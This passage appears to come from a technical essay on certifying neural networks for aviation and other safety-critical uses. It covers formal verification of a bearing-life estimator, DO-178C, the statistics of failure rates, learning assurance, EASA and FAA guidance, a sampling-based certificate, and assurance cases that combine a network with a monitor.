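Stability is local robustness for an estimate in hours, where *h* is the largest permitted change. Monotonicity means that signs of greater wear never lengthen the estimated life. Kirov and Rollini (2024) call both properties non-functional requirements in *Benchmark*. Neither determines how long a bearing will last. A third kind of property in the competition benchmark comes closer by requiring the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges.

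Proving stability for every possible *x* would require two copies of the network in one formula, as with global robustness for the ACAS Xu networks. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, checked the properties only around the points of a test dataset. At each point f(x) is a known number, so one copy is enough. They combined a method for calculating bounds on the output with a simulation that searches for counterexamples. They left to future work the question of how much is lost by checking only around test points.

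Comparing each new estimate only with the estimate at the test point can miss a violation of monotonicity. Suppose a bearing's estimated remaining life is 100 hours at the test point, 80 hours when the vibration is 5% stronger and 95 hours when it is 10% stronger. Both new estimates are below 100, so the comparison finds nothing wrong. But between 5% and 10%, the estimate rises by 15 hours while the bearing gets worse.

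The competition's stability properties each change 2 to 16 input values by 5% to 40%. If ten sensors each supplied 30 readings, the input would have 300 values, and at least 284 of them would stay fixed, whereas real noise would probably affect all 300.

Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its certification objectives. The report recommends no particular tool. EASA names networks with many inputs as a subject for further research.

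### How ordinary software is certified

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. Its levels reflect how severe the effect of a software failure could be, from A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no effect). Developers have to meet more objectives for levels closer to A.

Many of these objectives assume that people designed the program. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and, at the higher levels, measure which parts of the code these tests execute. If no requirement leads to a piece of code, or no test reaches it, someone has to explain why it is there. Developers can use these checks to find behaviour that the requirements don't specify.

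The supplement DO-333 allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs. The proof method must be sound, and the developers must justify its assumptions. They still need to run some tests on the actual hardware. The railway standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods at its two highest safety levels.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats the claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Whether this is true depends on whether following a dangerous specification counts as a failure. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, the flight control software was following its designers' specification when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading.

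### Three billion hours without a failure

DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, although aircraft systems as a whole must meet one. For catastrophic failures, the usual limit is one per billion flight hours. Testing cannot show that software meets such a limit.

Assume that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance:

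e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

For this bound to be one in a billion, *n* has to be about three billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would have to fly for roughly another 200 years.

The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble later use and that the software stays the same. If a team retrains a network, it has to start counting test hours again from zero. Simulation is much faster. Ten thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would finish in under two weeks, but simulation would never reveal a failure whose cause is missing from the simulator. Even if all 1.5 million simulated encounters in the earlier work on ACAS Xu had ended without a failure, they would only have shown that fewer than about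 two encounters in a million fail.

Certification therefore relies largely on how people developed the software and what they can show about its design. In a neural network, training produces much of what engineers would otherwise have designed.

### What traceability and coverage miss

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks, because neither the weights nor the code that runs them represents design choices. He also argues that measuring how much of the code the tests execute does not help, because it is too easy to reach 100%. The small network from the ACAS Xu section shows why:

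f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

At x = −1 both units are inactive, and at x = 2 both are active, so these two tests execute the whole program and put each unit in both of its states. But the output changes only between x = 0 and x = 1, where only the first unit is active, and neither test is in that range.

Some of the older process still works, because programmers write ordinary code to run the trained network and can trace that code to a description of the network's layers and weights. Cofer locates the gap earlier, between the requirements and the trained network.

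### Learning assurance

EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for the work of showing that a team has found and corrected errors in the data and training. Engineers often draw the development of ordinary software as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds steps for data and training in the middle, which turns the V into a W. Cofer outlines a similar process from the draft of a joint standard by SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards:

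1. The developers use the system's requirements to define the operational design domain and the datasets. They show that the data are complete and representative for this domain, then train the network.
2. They check the trained network's behaviour between its training examples (generalisation), after small changes to them (stability) and near the limits of the domain (robustness).
3. They implement the network and check the code by conventional methods.
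4. They show that the implementation keeps the network's properties on the hardware that will run it.

The network competition uses "robustness" for what this outline calls stability, so a claim that a network is robust can mean two different things.

The operational design domain partly replaces detailed requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 study, quotes EASA's demand that the domain provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". This makes a form of coverage check possible again. Suppose engineers describe a bearing's operating conditions by speed, load, temperature, age and vibration, and divide each into ten ranges, which gives 100,000 combinations. A dataset of 40,000 recordings must leave at least 60,000 of them empty, and a program can list those. This check is weaker than the one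 for the A-7 tables, where passing meant that the table defined a value for every case in the row. A recording in every combination only makes it more likely that the network has learned something sensible there.

Proofs can do more if the network has few inputs and approximates a known function. In a presentation hosted by MathWorks, Collins Aerospace describes dividing the input space into regions and proving that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout a region. Like the comparison of a safety net with its table, this proof requires a reference for the right answer, but engineers know a bearing's true remaining life only after the bearing has failed.

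According to the 2026 study, EASA sets objectives for learning assurance, but no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA started a research project, MLEAP, in 2022 to help with this. The *MLEAP Final Report* describes the project's task as recommending methods and tools for the requirements on machine-learning components.

### Rules still in preparation

In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal also allows for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect this general framework to the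 existing regulations. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) presented the first proposal together with a concept paper still labelled "Proposed Issue 03".

The joint standard is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Older documents use the number AS6983. Christensen and colleagues also use it, and in 2026 they still described the standard as forthcoming.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance, and its technical centre has sponsored work on a different approach, called Overarching Properties. Developers have to argue that the defined behaviour is the one people want, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last property matters most for a network, because it covers the effects of unplanned behaviour without requiring a reason for each weight. The FAA's *Assurance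 of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023) works towards this approach but is not FAA policy. A later report from the technical centre applies the approach to a network that helps align an aircraft with the runway, and concludes that it needs further work before it is robust and practical at different levels of criticality.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that is not yet a full international standard. The process industry's main standard for safety systems, IEC 61511, has no requirements specific to neural networks, so a team that wanted a network to control the relief valve on a pressurised tank would find no equivalent of learning assurance there.

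### A certificate based on samples

Levy and Perl proposed a statistical alternative in April 2026. A regulator first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then estimates the probability by sampling, without needing access to the weights. For a single input, such as one photograph, their method works as follows:

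1. Create random variations of the input within the permitted range and run the network on them.
2. For each variation, record the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, try to transform them so that they do.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold.

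A second tool repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The fourth step saves much testing because the curve can predict failures that no sample contained. But a value with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations above the mean, and a thousand samples seldom go beyond four. The test in the third step therefore gives little evidence that the curve is accurate in the far tail, where these rare failures lie. Suppose one variation in a million, such as a particular pattern of glare, makes a car's network miss a pedestrian. A thousand samples have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

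They cite a comparison with exact results for small ACAS Xu networks, in which the estimates were off by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This accuracy is useful if a network fails fairly often. For a limit of one in a billion, even an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be a million times the limit.

The margin of error causes another problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. For results between 0 and 1, a margin of *t* with 99% confidence requires

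n = ln 100 / (2t²)

With t = 0.01, this is about 23,000 inputs, which is practical. With t = 10⁻⁹, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million inputs per second. Counting failures instead would require about 4.6 billion samples without a single failure for the same confidence. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the number of samples in advance and that the inequality is very conservative, but they do not give the number for their own limit.

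The paper illustrates the framework with an emergency braking system and adopts the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. The example describes the procedure but reports no measured results. It would also need a careful conversion from inputs to hours, since a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour. The proposal requires regulators to state which risk they accept. Its sampling could support much less demanding limits, but it does not yet offer a practical way to demonstrate the aviation limit.

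### Can partial evidence support level A?

If no single proof or test is enough, developers can combine several in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides a claim such as "the system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Christensen and colleagues describe one for the ACAS Xu safety net as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The argument depends on the system's agreement with the table.

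Without such a table, the argument has to combine weaker evidence. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses one such error in 100,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error goes unnoticed at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Developers could support both figures by testing. By the rule of three, the first needs about 30,000 hours without an error, and the second needs about 300,000 deliberately provoked errors, all of which the monitor catches. But suppose glare causes 1% of the network's errors and makes the monitor miss every one of them. The combined rate is then at least 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the limit. Separate tests of the two parts might not reveal this, so the case for level A depends on whether the developers can show that the parts do not fail together.

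Cofer believes that simple networks, meaning those with a small number of well-defined numerical inputs with known limits, can reach level A. The developers would have to complete the full learning assurance process and use formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. In one of his examples, he and two co-authors used the solver Marabou to show that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

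Cofer does not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet these objectives yet. At level D, he would accept a network as a "black box", tested only against its requirements. Levy and Perl disagree with him most clearly on this point, since they propose black-box sampling even for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

Christensen and colleagues take a view closer to Cofer's. They report that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional processes up to level C in selected applications, including a network that classifies runway signs. Above that level, they consider standard verification methods insufficient. They also cite a literature review that found no single method sufficient at all levels, because proofs, monitors and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives. They propose the safety net as a solution.

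NASA (2024) is more cautious about what the combined evidence can establish. Its report identifies "relevant and necessary evidence" for learned components in aircraft, but that evidence may not be sufficient.

Cofer's view is convincing for small networks whose whole input domain engineers can define and check. For a network that steers by camera, nobody has shown that the available evidence is enough for level A. Run-time assurance could remove the need to show this, because engineers could develop both the monitor and the fallback as ordinary level A software, as long as the monitor does not depend on the camera.
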